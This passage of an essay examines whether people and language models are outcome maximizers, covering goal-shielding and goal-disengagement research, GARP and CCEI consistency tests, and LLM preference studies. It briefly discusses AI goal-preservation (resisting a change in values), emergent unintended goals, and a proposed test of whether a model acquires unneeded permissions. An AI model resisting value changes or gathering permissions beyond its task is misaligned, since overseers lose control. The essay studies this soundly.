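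*Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* reports two studies in which people were less inclined to want to change a trait the more closely it was tied to morality, and more inclined the more closely it was tied to well-being. The researchers controlled for how much of each trait people thought they already had, so the result isn't just due to people believing they are already honest enough. One would expect this pattern from an agent that changes how it pursues its ends while protecting the ends themselves. The effect of morality was small, though, with standardized coefficients of −0.14 and −0.09, so people protect their moral traits only slightly more than their other traits.

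## How do people juggle, protect and give up their goals?

How talkative or diligent people are depends a good deal on what they are trying to do at the moment. If a person's momentary goals all served one ranking of outcomes, she would be an outcome maximizer even though her goals kept changing. Premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers, therefore depends on how and why people stick to a goal, switch to another, or give one up.

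### Ruth's week

Suppose Ruth is an accountant who plays the cello. This week she wants to study for a professional exam, stay fit, see her friends, and practise for an audition with a city orchestra.

*A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002) applies the psychology of thought and memory to motivation. In this theory, Ruth's goals are ideas in her memory, linked to one another and to the means of achieving them. Seeing her cello case may remind her of the audition, and thinking of the audition may remind her to practise.

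Several means can lead to one goal. Ruth can stay fit by running, swimming or cycling to work, so if the pool is closed she can run instead. One means can also serve several goals. When Ruth runs with a friend, she gets exercise and spends time with the friend. Kruglanski and his colleagues call such a means multifinal. A means to one goal can also harm another. If Ruth practises the cello past midnight, she will be too tired to study the next day.

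Kruglanski's student Catalina Köpetz explains the theory in detail in her dissertation, *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (2007). Ruth's commitment to a goal depends on how much she values it and how likely she thinks she is to achieve it, which is close to an expected utility. But her attention is limited, so the more she gives to one goal, the less she has for the others. Which goals she considers at all depends on what has recently come to mind.

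In one of Köpetz's experiments, people chose which foods they would accept for lunch. Those she had subtly reminded of their other goals accepted fewer foods, and kept to ones that would save them time. A maximizer would also want a quick lunch on a busy day, but it wouldn't need a reminder to take its other goals into account.

Psychologists often draw a person's goals as a pyramid, with specific actions at the bottom and general values at the top. If Ruth maximizes one thing, it might be one of the values at the top. *Aiming at a Moving Target*, a paper on conflict between personal goals, describes values such as security and self-direction as guidelines for setting goals, because nobody ever finishes achieving them. Ruth could still try to get as much security as possible, but the pyramid doesn't require this or set a rate at which she would give up security for independence.

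### Keeping other goals out of mind

On Wednesday evening Ruth studies for two hours and hardly thinks about the cello. Psychologists call this goal shielding, which means suppressing competing goals while pursuing one. James Shah, Ron Friedman and Arie Kruglanski reported six studies of it in *Forgetting all else* (2002).

The experiments used a lexical decision task, in which a person sees a string of letters and decides as quickly as possible whether it is a word. People generally respond faster to a word related to what they already have in mind. Before each string, participants saw either a word for their current goal or a neutral word. They took longer to recognize words for their other goals after the goal word than after the neutral one.

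Shielding was stronger when people were more committed to the current goal. It also varied with how tenacious they were, how much they disliked leaving questions open, and how anxious or depressed they were. It was stronger against goals that served the same higher purpose, and weaker against goals that would help with the current one. So when Ruth sets out to swim, we would expect her to suppress the idea of running more than the idea of buying new goggles.

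Shah and Kruglanski also tested whether a competing goal affects how hard people work, which a slow key press doesn't show. Participants solved anagrams, expecting to do a second task afterwards. The experimenters flashed the name of the second task to some of them, too briefly for them to notice. Köpetz reports that these participants gave up on the anagrams sooner, solved fewer, and cared less about how well they had done. Researchers have failed to repeat several well-known experiments with hidden cues of this sort, so the result calls for some caution.

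The cause of shielding is also disputed. McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Inhibition in goal systems*, propose that shielding is a side effect of memory, since recalling one thing tends to make related things harder to recall. On their account, Ruth would lose track of the cello much as someone who has just recalled a new phone number may struggle to recall the old one.

Whatever causes goal shielding, people can strengthen it with if–then plans. *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) found that these plans helped in two field experiments, one on dieting and one on sport. A dieter might decide in advance that if she craves junk food, she will ignore the craving.

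Shielding is compatible with maximizing. An agent that can think about only a few things at once will often do better by finishing one of them, and it makes sense to ignore running if swimming will do as well. But how strongly people shield a goal depends on how committed they are to it, and that goal may not be the one that matters most. Köpetz notes that shielding becomes inefficient when someone pursues a minor goal and shuts out a major one. Some people seem to have learned to correct for this. Seeing a temptation reminds successful dieters of their diet.

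### Permission to stop

By Thursday Ruth feels her studying has gone well, and she goes out with friends. In *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, Fishbach and Dhar (2005) studied whether people who feel they are making progress toward a goal become more willing to act against it.

Researchers asked 45 female students who wanted to lose weight to colour in an arrow to show how far they were from their ideal weight. The scale under the arrow ended at 5 pounds for some and at 25 for others. Four pounds fills most of the 5-pound scale but little of the 25-pound one, so the longer scale made the remaining distance look small. Each woman then chose a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift. Of those with the 25-pound scale, 85 percent took the chocolate, compared with 58 percent of those with the 5-pound scale. The women with the 25-pound scale had reported being further from their ideal weight, by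 11.7 pounds on average against 3.9, no doubt partly because the other women could not mark more than 5.

In another study, 40 students wrote down how long they had spent on course work the day before. The form looked reused, with another student's crossed-out answer of either "30 minutes" or "5 hours" still visible. Both groups had worked for about three hours, but the students who saw "30 minutes" felt they were making more progress and were more interested in going out, watching television and having fun.

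How people think about their effort also affects whether they stick to a goal. Fishbach and Dhar had 50 students imagine working hard towards a goal, for instance by studying all day. They asked half whether this would make them feel committed to the goal, and the other half whether it would make them feel they had made progress. Those asked about progress said they were more likely to do something that conflicted with the goal afterwards, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 7, against 4.0 for those asked about commitment. Progress that people only expect to make can have a similar effect. Gym-goers on their way in to exercise wanted a fatty dinner more than those on their way out did, although the exercise itself may have affected their appetites.

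These samples are small, and several of the results only just reach statistical significance. If they hold, though, they are hard to reconcile with a simple picture of maximizing. A maximizer could study for three hours and then go out, because the fourth hour may add less than the first. But its choice would depend on how much work it had actually done, and the hours these students had actually worked hardly predicted their interest in leisure.

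*Vicarious Goal Fulfillment* reports that people with high self-control made more indulgent choices when a healthy food was available than when it wasn't. Just having the chance to eat well seems to have partly satisfied their wish to do so. Suppose Ruth picks a baked potato over fries when those are the only two dishes, but picks the fries when the menu also includes a salad. Like the polite guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake, she can't be choosing from a single ranking of the dishes.

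### Good enough

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier offer a mechanism for this easing off. They model a person pursuing a goal as a feedback system, like a thermostat. She compares her present state with the one she wants and acts to reduce the difference. A second process compares how fast she is closing the gap with how fast she expects to. She feels bad and tries harder when her progress is too slow, and feels good and eases off when it is faster than expected. They call this easing off "coasting".

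Suppose Ruth plans to read 20 pages a day from Monday and has read 100 by Thursday night, 20 more than planned. On Friday she feels pleased and practises the cello instead. Someone maximizing her exam mark would keep reading, since every page might help. Coasting may lose Ruth a few marks, but it frees her to deal with other goals and whatever else comes up.

Herbert Simon had described a similar way of choosing in the 1950s, which he called satisficing. The chooser sets a standard, called an aspiration level, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. If options turn out better or worse than she expected, she adjusts the standard.

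Ruth is looking for a flat. She would score the first one 60 out of 100, the second 74 and the third 90. If her aspiration level is 70, she takes the second flat and never sees the third. A maximizer with free access to all three would take the third. Brown's 80-percent agent could take either the second or the third, since both score above 72 (80 percent of 90). But the agent has to find the best flat before it can accept any, while Ruth only has to compare each flat with her own standard.

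Ruth does not behave like an outcome maximizer, even one whose utility function gives 1 to any flat scoring at least 70 and 0 to the rest. Such a maximizer could never be certain that the flat had no hidden damp, so it would keep paying for surveys to raise its confidence from 99 percent to 99.9, and it would always have a use for more money. Ruth signs the lease and stops thinking about it. An agent with a modest goal can still be a maximizer if it does everything possible to make sure of reaching that goal, whereas a satisficer also accepts a search that is good enough.

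Simon also considered how someone with many goals decides which to pursue next. As Köpetz describes his 1967 account, goals form a queue ordered by importance, and each gets some time. Emotions can interrupt the queue. If Ruth smells smoke while she is practising, fear makes her deal with the fire first. This arrangement needs an order of priority that changes with events, but it doesn't need a common scale on which an hour of music is worth a certain number of minutes with friends. It can fail when one goal repeatedly takes up the time meant for others, as happens in addiction.

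### Letting go of the audition

Ruth has now failed the orchestra's audition twice. In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger described what tends to happen when people can't get something they were committed to getting. At first they try harder. Then they become angry, and if that doesn't help, their spirits fall. They gradually recover as they come to care less about the goal. Klinger regarded the low spirits as a normal part of giving it up.

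Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues distinguish goal disengagement, which is withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal, from reengagement, which is taking up another. Ruth might stop practising for the audition but still long for the job, or lose her commitment but keep practising out of habit. On their theory, either kind of partial disengagement is bad for her. To reengage, she might seek a place in another orchestra, join an amateur quartet, or pursue something other than music.

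Veronika Brandstätter studies the period before people give up a goal. As setbacks pile up, people may enter what she calls an action crisis, in which they are torn between going on and giving up and start to weigh the costs and benefits again. This suggests that people normally commit to a goal, protect it, and reconsider whether it is worth pursuing only when things go badly.

The newest synthesis of this research, *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025), combines 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. People in an action crisis were more likely to disengage (correlation 0.36). The table gives the correlations between three kinds of goal adjustment and how people were doing. "Flexibility" is a general readiness to modify one's goals, and "ill-being" covers problems such as stress, anxiety and depression.

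| | Wellbeing | Ill-being | Progress towards goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Reengagement | 0.26 | −0.21 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 | 0.16 |

People who let go of goals more readily are slightly less distressed, but no happier. Those who find new goals are both happier and less distressed. Even the largest of these correlations, 0.33, is modest. It means that someone in the more flexible half of the population has about a 61 percent chance of being in the happier half.

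It is also unclear what causes what. Happier people may find it easier to take up new goals, a possibility Haase (2021) set out to test in two longitudinal studies. Only about 36 percent of the studies in the meta-analysis were longitudinal or experimental, though those gave broadly similar results. The meta-analysis rates the overall evidence as low to moderate, because findings varied a good deal between studies and journals may have left out weak results. An earlier meta-analysis of 33 samples, *Goal adjustment capacities and health* by Barlow, Wrosch and McGrath, covered the same two capacities and found effects that Haase describes as small to medium.

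### A maximizer also quits

A maximizer would sometimes give up too, so all this quitting is not in itself evidence for premise 3. Suppose Ruth values a place in the orchestra at 100 and has a 10 percent chance of winning one if she tries again, which would take time and effort she values at 4. Trying again then has an expected value of 6. An amateur quartet is worth 8 to her after subtracting the time and effort it takes, and she has time to pursue only one of them. A maximizer in her position would give up on the orchestra and join the quartet.

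value of persisting = 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6

value of the alternative = 8

A maximizer in Ruth's position would quit. If her chance were 20 percent, persisting would be worth 16 and it would carry on. A maximizer doesn't count the effort she has already put in, so it may well give up sooner than a person who can't bear to waste ten years of practice.

Quitting a goal is therefore evidence against maximizing only if people quit at the wrong times, and nobody has established when they should quit. Hugh Riddell, who worked on the 2025 meta-analysis, told Curtin University that the next step is to find out when people should persist and when they should change course.

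The sum accounts for switching goals and for quitting after bad news, but not for a change in the 100. According to research cited in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, people who cope well with setbacks often revise their priorities and standards as well as their plans. A year after quitting, Ruth may honestly think that an orchestra job would have been worth only 40 rather than 100, and that she is better off as she is.

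A maximizer that stopped pursuing the job because the odds were poor would still value it at 100. If the orchestra offered it a place without an audition, it would accept at once, whereas the new Ruth might say no. Omohundro's argument also implies that a maximizer would resist coming to value the job less, since it would then do less to get it.

Ruth could still be a maximizer. Perhaps she only ever wanted the job as a means to something else, such as a life with music in it, and has learned that a quartet provides that just as well. Then she has corrected a mistaken estimate, as any maximizer would. Or perhaps she wants above all to be content, and gave up wanting the job because wanting it made her miserable. To distinguish these cases from a real change in what she values for its own sake, we would have to know what her final goals were before she quit. Questionnaires about how easily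 people let go of goals don't measure that.

The grief that Klinger described is also hard to explain if Ruth is maximizing a sum. Once a maximizer has chosen the quartet, months of low spirits over the orchestra only make her worse off. The prospect of grief might keep people from quitting too soon, but that would be a benefit of being disposed to grieve, and Ruth doesn't choose to grieve in order to get it.

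In five studies, Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfinality*, also found that people think a means works better for one goal if it harms another. Among 96 people with tattoos, those who remembered more pain thought the tattoo had better served the purpose they got it for, with a correlation of 0.42. Students also rated a mouthwash as more effective when the label indicated that it burned. Burning may be a reasonable sign that a mouthwash is strong, but it is harder to see why pain should make a tattoo better at preserving a particular memory.

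### The cost of thinking

A defender of maximizing can answer many of these cases by counting the cost of thought. Comparing options takes time and effort, so an agent that always worked out the best action would often do worse than one that used a quick rule. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited capacity to think. Such a mind uses the decision procedure that maximizes

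expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of using the procedure

This calculation can lead to satisficing. Suppose the flats Ruth might see are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes effort worth 2 points to her. If she already has a flat that scores *a*, another viewing will improve on it by (100 − *a*)² / 200 on average. She should stop when that gain no longer exceeds 2 points, which happens at *a* = 80. Her best policy is therefore to take the first flat that scores 80 or more, as a satisficer with that aspiration level would.

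Much of the other behavior fits the same pattern. Shielding a goal from its competitors saves attention. Coasting on one goal frees effort for others that need it more. People who reconsider a goal only when they reach a crisis avoid a daily review that would nearly always lead to the same decision. Even the dieters' arrows may make some sense, because the end points of a scale usually indicate what is normal, and someone who sees a scale running to 25 pounds may reasonably infer that 4 is not many.

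The reply is strong, but it requires that the effort of thinking be measurable before anyone sees the behavior. If a theorist may choose the figures afterward, some set of them will fit almost anything, and the claim that people maximize becomes as empty as it was for the twitching robot. The theory must also predict what happens when the effort changes. In Ruth's case, it predicts that if online tours cut the effort of a viewing from 2 points to half a point, her standard should rise from 80 to 90.

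Ruth can't compare every decision procedure before choosing one, because the comparison would take more effort than it saved. Evolution, upbringing or practice must have supplied most of her procedures. She may then act as a well-designed maximizer would without searching for the best outcome, which makes her at most a representable maximizer. A defender of premise 3 can accept that. But if her restraint comes only from the effort of searching, an agent with the same ends that could think with much less effort would set higher standards and search for longer. Her restraint would not disappear in this way if it came from a change in what she wanted, as when the orchestra stopped mattering to her.

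## Do the choices of people and language models fit a single utility function?

Ruth may be a representable maximizer even if she never searches for the best outcome. Economists can test whether someone is a representable maximizer by giving her a series of budgets and checking whether any of her purchases contradict each other. The test allows only utility functions that depend on how much of each good she ends up with, and it assumes that she would always like more of something. This rules out functions like the one that fitted the twitching robot.

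### Two shopping trips

Suppose Lena buys only bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cheeses. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cheeses.

| | Cost of 2 loaves and 4 cheeses | Cost of 4 loaves and 2 cheeses |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

On Monday Lena could have bought Tuesday's basket for 8 and spent the other 2 on more food. If she was maximizing anything that increases with bread and cheese, she must like Monday's basket better. But on Tuesday she could have had Monday's basket for 8, and she spent 10 on the other one. No utility function can give each basket a higher number than the other. (She also bought more of whichever food was dearer, which is a hint that something is wrong.)

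GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, rules out contradictions like this one, including those that only appear through a longer chain of purchases. Write p_t for the prices on day t, x_t for the basket Lena buys that day, and p_t · x for the cost of any basket x at those prices. Then:

x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t

x_t is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of such comparisons leads from x_t to x_s

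GARP: if x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s

If Lena's choices rank one basket at least as high as another, she must never buy the second when the first would have cost less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function of the permitted kind fits all of them. His theorem turns the question into a set of inequalities. A suitable function exists exactly when we can find a utility u_t for each basket and a positive number λ_t for each day such that, for every pair of days,

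u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (p_t · x_s − p_t · x_t)

Here λ_t is roughly the utility of a little more money on day t. Lena's purchases give

u_Tuesday − u_Monday ≤ λ_Monday × (8 − 10)

u_Monday − u_Tuesday ≤ λ_Tuesday × (8 − 10)

Adding the two lines gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, so no solution exists.

Now suppose that she had bought 4 loaves and 3 cheeses on Monday, and 3 loaves and 4 cheeses on Tuesday, again for 10 each time. On either day the other basket would have cost 11, so she never turned down anything she could afford in favor of something she later rejected. The inequalities hold if both utilities are 0 and both λs are 1, and those numbers provide a utility function:

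U = the smaller of (loaves + 2 × cheeses − 10) and (2 × loaves + cheeses − 10)

Both baskets score 0, and nothing else Lena could have afforded on either day scores more. Many other functions fit these two purchases just as well, so even passing the test perfectly doesn't show which function she has, or whether she has one in mind at all.

### Measuring the contradiction

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP, so researchers usually report how severe the failure is. The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, multiplies every budget by the same fraction e and counts a rejected basket only if it fits within the smaller budget. The score is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. Lena spent 10 on each purchase, and the basket she rejected would have cost 8. When e is above 0.8, both comparisons count and they conflict. At 0.8, the smaller budgets cover the rejected baskets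 with nothing left over, so her purchases could come from someone who likes the two baskets equally, and her CCEI is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the score as a measure of waste. For any well-behaved utility function we attribute to Lena, she could have done as well on at least one of the two days with about 20 percent less money. The score describes only her worst day, so someone who scores 0.8 over fifty purchases may have chosen sensibly in nearly all of them.

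### What would random choices score?

Lena's test was easy to pass. If she had spent all of her 10 each day but picked a point on the budget line at random, she would have contradicted herself only by buying fewer than 3⅓ loaves on Monday and fewer than 3⅓ cheeses on Tuesday. Each of those has a probability of one third, so both would happen one time in nine, and a random shopper would pass eight times in nine.

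In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this problem by simulating people who choose at random and seeing how they score. Choi, Fisman and colleagues ran his check on their own experiment in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (2007), simulating 25,000 people for each number of choices.

| Choices per person | Random choosers who pass GARP | Who score above 0.95 | Who score above 0.90 |
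|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |

The real experiment had 50 choices, and random choosers averaged only 0.60 on it. The subjects were 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. In each round they saw a line on a graph and clicked on a point to divide their budget between two accounts. The computer picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. A subject could play safe by putting equal amounts in both, or gamble by putting more in the cheaper one. The budget lines varied at random and often crossed, which gave subjects many chances to contradict themselves. The experimenters paid each person for one round, chosen at random at the end.

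The subjects' CCEI scores were too high to be the result of random choice. They averaged 0.954, and 60 of the 93 subjects scored above 0.95, a common though arbitrary threshold for treating someone as a utility maximizer.

However, some of the choices did not fit expected-utility theory. One man put everything in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as if he cared only about the average payoff. When the prices were close, he divided his tokens almost equally, as if he couldn't bear any risk. An expected-utility function can describe either habit but not both. Choi and colleagues estimated preferences for 80 subjects, and 56 of them favored the safe option at least somewhat more than expected utility allows. GARP requires only that a person's choices fit a ranking of bundles, and doesn't impose the independence axiom that people break in the Allais paradox. So someone can nearly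 pass GARP and still not be the expected-utility maximizer that Omohundro describes.

### Shoppers, givers and children

People outside a university do somewhat worse. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a 25-round version online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. The average score was 0.881, even though a test with 25 rounds is easier than one with 50. Older people scored about 0.05 lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored about 0.03 lower than those with high incomes.

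These differences seem to matter outside the experiment. In the version published in 2014, Choi and colleagues report that a consistency score one standard deviation higher goes with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. The link remained after they controlled for other likely causes, such as past income. This suggests that the score reflects more than skill at the experiment's graph task, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

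The CCEI may still be a poor measure of an individual. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) cites Nitsch and colleagues (2022), who found that the CCEI and similar scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. It also analyzes an older experiment in which 154 people made 50 choices among three assets instead of two. The average score was 0.870, and only 20 people satisfied GARP in all their choices. Most of these people are counterexamples to premise 1 of the argument from character, that people are coherent, if it means that people never contradict themselves. The experiments support the premise fairly well if it means that people's contradictions are usually small.

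Fitting a utility function doesn't require anyone to be selfish. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked whether a concern for fairness or for other people could also fit a well-behaved ranking. They used the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another, and varied the cost of giving from round to round. They report in the abstract that over 98 percent of subjects made consistent choices.

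Suppose Lena always spends half of her tokens on herself and half on the stranger. The stranger gets more when giving is cheaper. Her choices satisfy GARP because they maximize her own payoff multiplied by his. But she could make the same choices by following a rule of fair shares, with no wish to maximize anything.

Children's choices are also fairly consistent. Berry, Harbaugh and Krause, in *Garp for kids*, compared 7-year-olds, 11-year-olds and college students. Even the 7-year-olds were much more consistent than random choosers. The 11-year-olds were more consistent than the 7-year-olds, but the students were no more consistent than the 11-year-olds. Mathematical ability didn't predict who chose consistently.

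That counts slightly against the idea that greater ability brings greater consistency, since college students can do much that 11-year-olds can't. Perhaps the test was too easy to show a difference between them. In the Dutch experiment, people with less education did score lower, by 0.026.

### GPT-3.5 divides its points

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of test to GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. The researchers told the model it was a human decision maker and had it divide 100 points between two commodities, 25 times at different prices. In one version the commodities were risky assets. In the others they were money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 choices in all, and gave the same tasks to 347 people in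 the United States.

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people. According to *Revealed Rationality*, its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four domains. Its behavior also varied much less from run to run than people's did from one person to the next.

But the model's consistency depended on the wording. Normally the researchers told it how many units of a good one point would buy. When they instead told it how many points one unit would cost, its consistency scores fell significantly, although the budgets were the same. A shopper with settled tastes would buy the same amount of tomatoes whether the label said "half a kilo per point" or "two points per kilo". The scores also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed options rather than anywhere on the budget line. Telling it to choose as a young child or an elderly person made little difference.

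A score near 1 is also less impressive than it looks. A program that always spent 50 points on each commodity would score exactly 1 at any prices, for the same reason Lena did with her fair shares.

Results were much weaker when the choices concerned morality. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025; first released in 2024) tested 39 models on five questions, including whether it is acceptable to hide the truth to spare someone's feelings and whether to accept some risk to a few people to save many. In each of 161 rounds, each model chose one of 100 sets of answers to all five questions. Each round offered different sets, so agreeing more on one question could mean agreeing less on another, much as buying more bread on a fixed budget means buying less cheese.

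Seror compared each model with simulated ones that chose at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95 percent of the random choosers, when we would expect about two by chance. Nine were more consistent than 90 percent of them, when we would expect about four. So a few models probably had fairly stable moral preferences, but 30 of the 39 didn't reach even the 90 percent threshold. One of the seven was a version of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters, which was tiny even at the time. Either consistency on this test takes little ability, or that model did well by chance.

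The lists may have made the models look less consistent than they were. If a model's preferred answers weren't among the 100 listed, it had to choose another, which could create a contradiction. Seror also warns that consistent answers may only imitate moral writing, and that the consistency may not extend to what a model does or advises.

### Are newer models more consistent?

Those models are several generations old, and later research suggests that models become more consistent as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. According to *Revealed Rationality*, the larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility, which are much stricter than GARP, but sometimes had unappealing goals that nobody had deliberately given them. Omohundro would have predicted roughly this result, though he expected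 systems to become consistent by rewriting themselves, whereas these models became more consistent as developers made them larger.

Other results reviewed in *Revealed Rationality* make it harder to treat the fitted functions as settled values. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, although models did substantially better when they reasoned longer before answering. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that some models' circular preferences leave them open to money pumps. Wen (2025) found that assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices considerably less consistent with GARP.

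Making a model pick one of two outcomes can also hide preferential gaps, as it does with people. A researcher who fits a utility function to the answers will assign a number to every outcome, whether or not the model could rank them. Offering "no preference" as an answer would help reveal these gaps, as would Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one of the outcomes.

The trend toward consistency could still be real. Bigger models and longer reasoning both seem to help, and a developer could train for consistency directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes such training, with 1 − CCEI as the penalty for choices from artificial budgets. A model with Lena's score would get a penalty of 0.2. No human needs to judge the answers, because the test compares the model's choices only with one another.

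If a developer did this and the model then passed every new test of the same kind, that would show that the training worked. It would be no evidence that capable systems become consistent by themselves, let alone that they start looking for ways to get what they want.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of choices and testing its consistency only within that role, since it isn't clear that a grocery shopper and an investment manager should share preferences. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it measures only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call local coherence. The same is true of experiments that test how people invest and how they give without checking how they trade off investing against giving.

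### Maximizers made from random numbers

Aguiar and Kashaev used GARP to predict people's choices. They started with Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting series of numbers such as sales, and trained it further on the purchases of artificial consumers who satisfied GARP. They then gave it the first 35 choices of each of the 154 people in the three-asset experiment and had it predict their later choices. The extra training reduced the error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over longer stretches. It improved predictions ten choices ahead for 121 of the 154 people.

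Ronny Fernandez considers a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. This result may give his view some support, because most of these people failed GARP, yet it helped to treat them as if they passed. But the improvement may have come from the model learning, from the artificial consumers, that people have a fixed budget and tend to buy less of what has become expensive. Testing whether maximization itself helped would require comparing this training with training on consumers who obey a budget and respond to prices but violate GARP.

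Aguiar and Kashaev generated the artificial consumers' choices with a program. For each purchase, it drew a random basket, kept it if it was consistent with the consumer's earlier purchases, and otherwise drew again. The researchers didn't write utility functions for the consumers, but Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits each consumer's whole record of 50 rounds. So these consumers are perfect representable maximizers, even though they had no desires guiding their choices.

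### What a pass shows

Choices made from a fixed habit can also fit a utility function. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put all their points in the same account in almost every round. Someone who always does this gets a CCEI of 1, because the choices maximize the number of points in that account. But the computer was equally likely to pay out from either account, so whenever the favored one was more expensive, the other offered the same chance of a larger payout.

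To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts swapped, and scored the combined set for consistency. Someone who cares only about money and knows that the accounts are equally likely to pay out should score just as high on the combined set as on the original. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Much of the original consistency was therefore compatible with habits that were bad for the people who had them.

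An outcome maximizer can also fail the test. Suppose one of the Berkeley subjects was a chemist who cared only about curing a disease, and who clicked at random to get back to her laboratory sooner. She would probably have scored around 0.60, although she was closer to being an outcome maximizer than the other subjects. Her score would have shown only that she didn't care about tokens. A person whose tastes changed during the session might also fail, even if she always chose the option she considered best at the time.

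Recording everything a person buys over many years may not give a better test. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, GARP becomes easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. In their example with two trips and two goods, 82 percent of all possible combinations of purchases satisfy GARP. With a third good, about 95 percent do, and with enough goods, almost all do. A shopper can violate GARP only by concentrating her spending on particular goods, and when there are hundreds of goods, most possible baskets spread spending too evenly for that.

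So a record of someone's whole life could pass the test because life contains so many different things. Andrews suggests that tests of language models might be more demanding in richer settings than the two-good choices Chen and colleagues used. Crawford and Tian's result implies that researchers would have to add budgets to make the test harder, since adding goods alone makes it easier. Adding budgets is feasible with a model, which can answer thousands of questions without fatigue affecting its answers.

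The experiments therefore do little to settle the argument from character. People nearly pass the tests, which supports premise 1 if that premise means that their preferences are roughly consistent within one menu of options. But this isn't evidence for or against premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers, because an outcome maximizer who cared about the tokens would pass, and the generous person, the creature of habit and the random number generator can pass too.

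### Paying to choose later

A better test would give people a chance to gain control over their future options. Suppose Lena is about to receive ten vouchers, and a coin flip will decide whether each is for the bakery or the cheese shop. Judging from her earlier choices, a bakery voucher is worth 10 to her and a cheese voucher 6. Each voucher is therefore worth 8 on average if the coin decides, and 10 if she can pick the shop. The experimenter offers to sell her the right to pick.

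value of control = number of vouchers × (10 − 8)

An outcome maximizer that cared about the vouchers would pay up to 20 for this right, or up to 200 if there were a hundred vouchers. Lena might choose perfectly among the baskets in front of her and still refuse to pay 5, because she doesn't think of her future options as something to manage.

One sale wouldn't prove much, since many people like having a choice even when it gets them nothing. The experimenter should also offer control when it is worthless, by making the two kinds of voucher equally good. An outcome maximizer's highest bid would be zero in that case and would rise as control became more valuable. Someone who just enjoys being in charge might pay about the same each time. A person who thinks ten vouchers are plenty would stop raising her bid long before 200.

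Someone willing to buy control when it is offered may not look for it otherwise. A harder version of the experiment would test whether Lena looks for control without being told it is available. She might notice that the schedule of vouchers was on an unlocked desk, or that the man who flips the coin would take a bribe. An honest person would use neither, so the experimenter would also need to include a legitimate way to gain control that takes some effort to find.

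A researcher could put a language model in a similar position by giving it a task, a budget, and a chance to spend some of the budget on permissions that the present task doesn't need but later ones might. The researcher should vary the price of the permissions and the number of tasks still to come. They would also have to repeat the experiment in several roles and wordings, since GPT-3.5 became less consistent when only the way a price was written changed.

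## What do addicts, obsessives, zealots and the extremely ambitious show?

Some people never seem to feel they have enough. A heroin user may sell his furniture to pay for the next dose, and a fighter may leave his children to defend a homeland. If any humans are outcome maximizers, these people are the most likely candidates. The argument from character would still need only one ordinary person who is coherent but not a maximizer, but these extreme cases might show what ordinary restraint depends on and how easily it fails.

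We can judge how close someone comes to maximizing by asking whether one end overrides her others, whether she finds new ways to pursue it when the usual ones fail, and whether she endorses it. Endorsement matters because Omohundro expects a maximizer to protect its goal, whereas a smoker who throws her cigarettes in the river is trying to get rid of hers.

### Addiction as a plan

Addiction looks like the opposite of rational choice, but Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually come from looking ahead and maximizing. In their model, a person's utility at each moment depends on how much of the addictive good she consumes (c), how much she consumes of everything else (y), and a stock (S) that her past consumption has built up. In its simplest form:

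change in S = c − δ × S

lifetime utility = total over time of e^(−σt) × u(y, c, S)

Here δ is how fast the effects of past use wear off, and σ is how heavily she discounts the future. With a harmful drug, a larger stock makes her life worse but makes the next dose worth more to her. She knows this, and counts the future harm as part of the drug's price. She is potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later, which happens when

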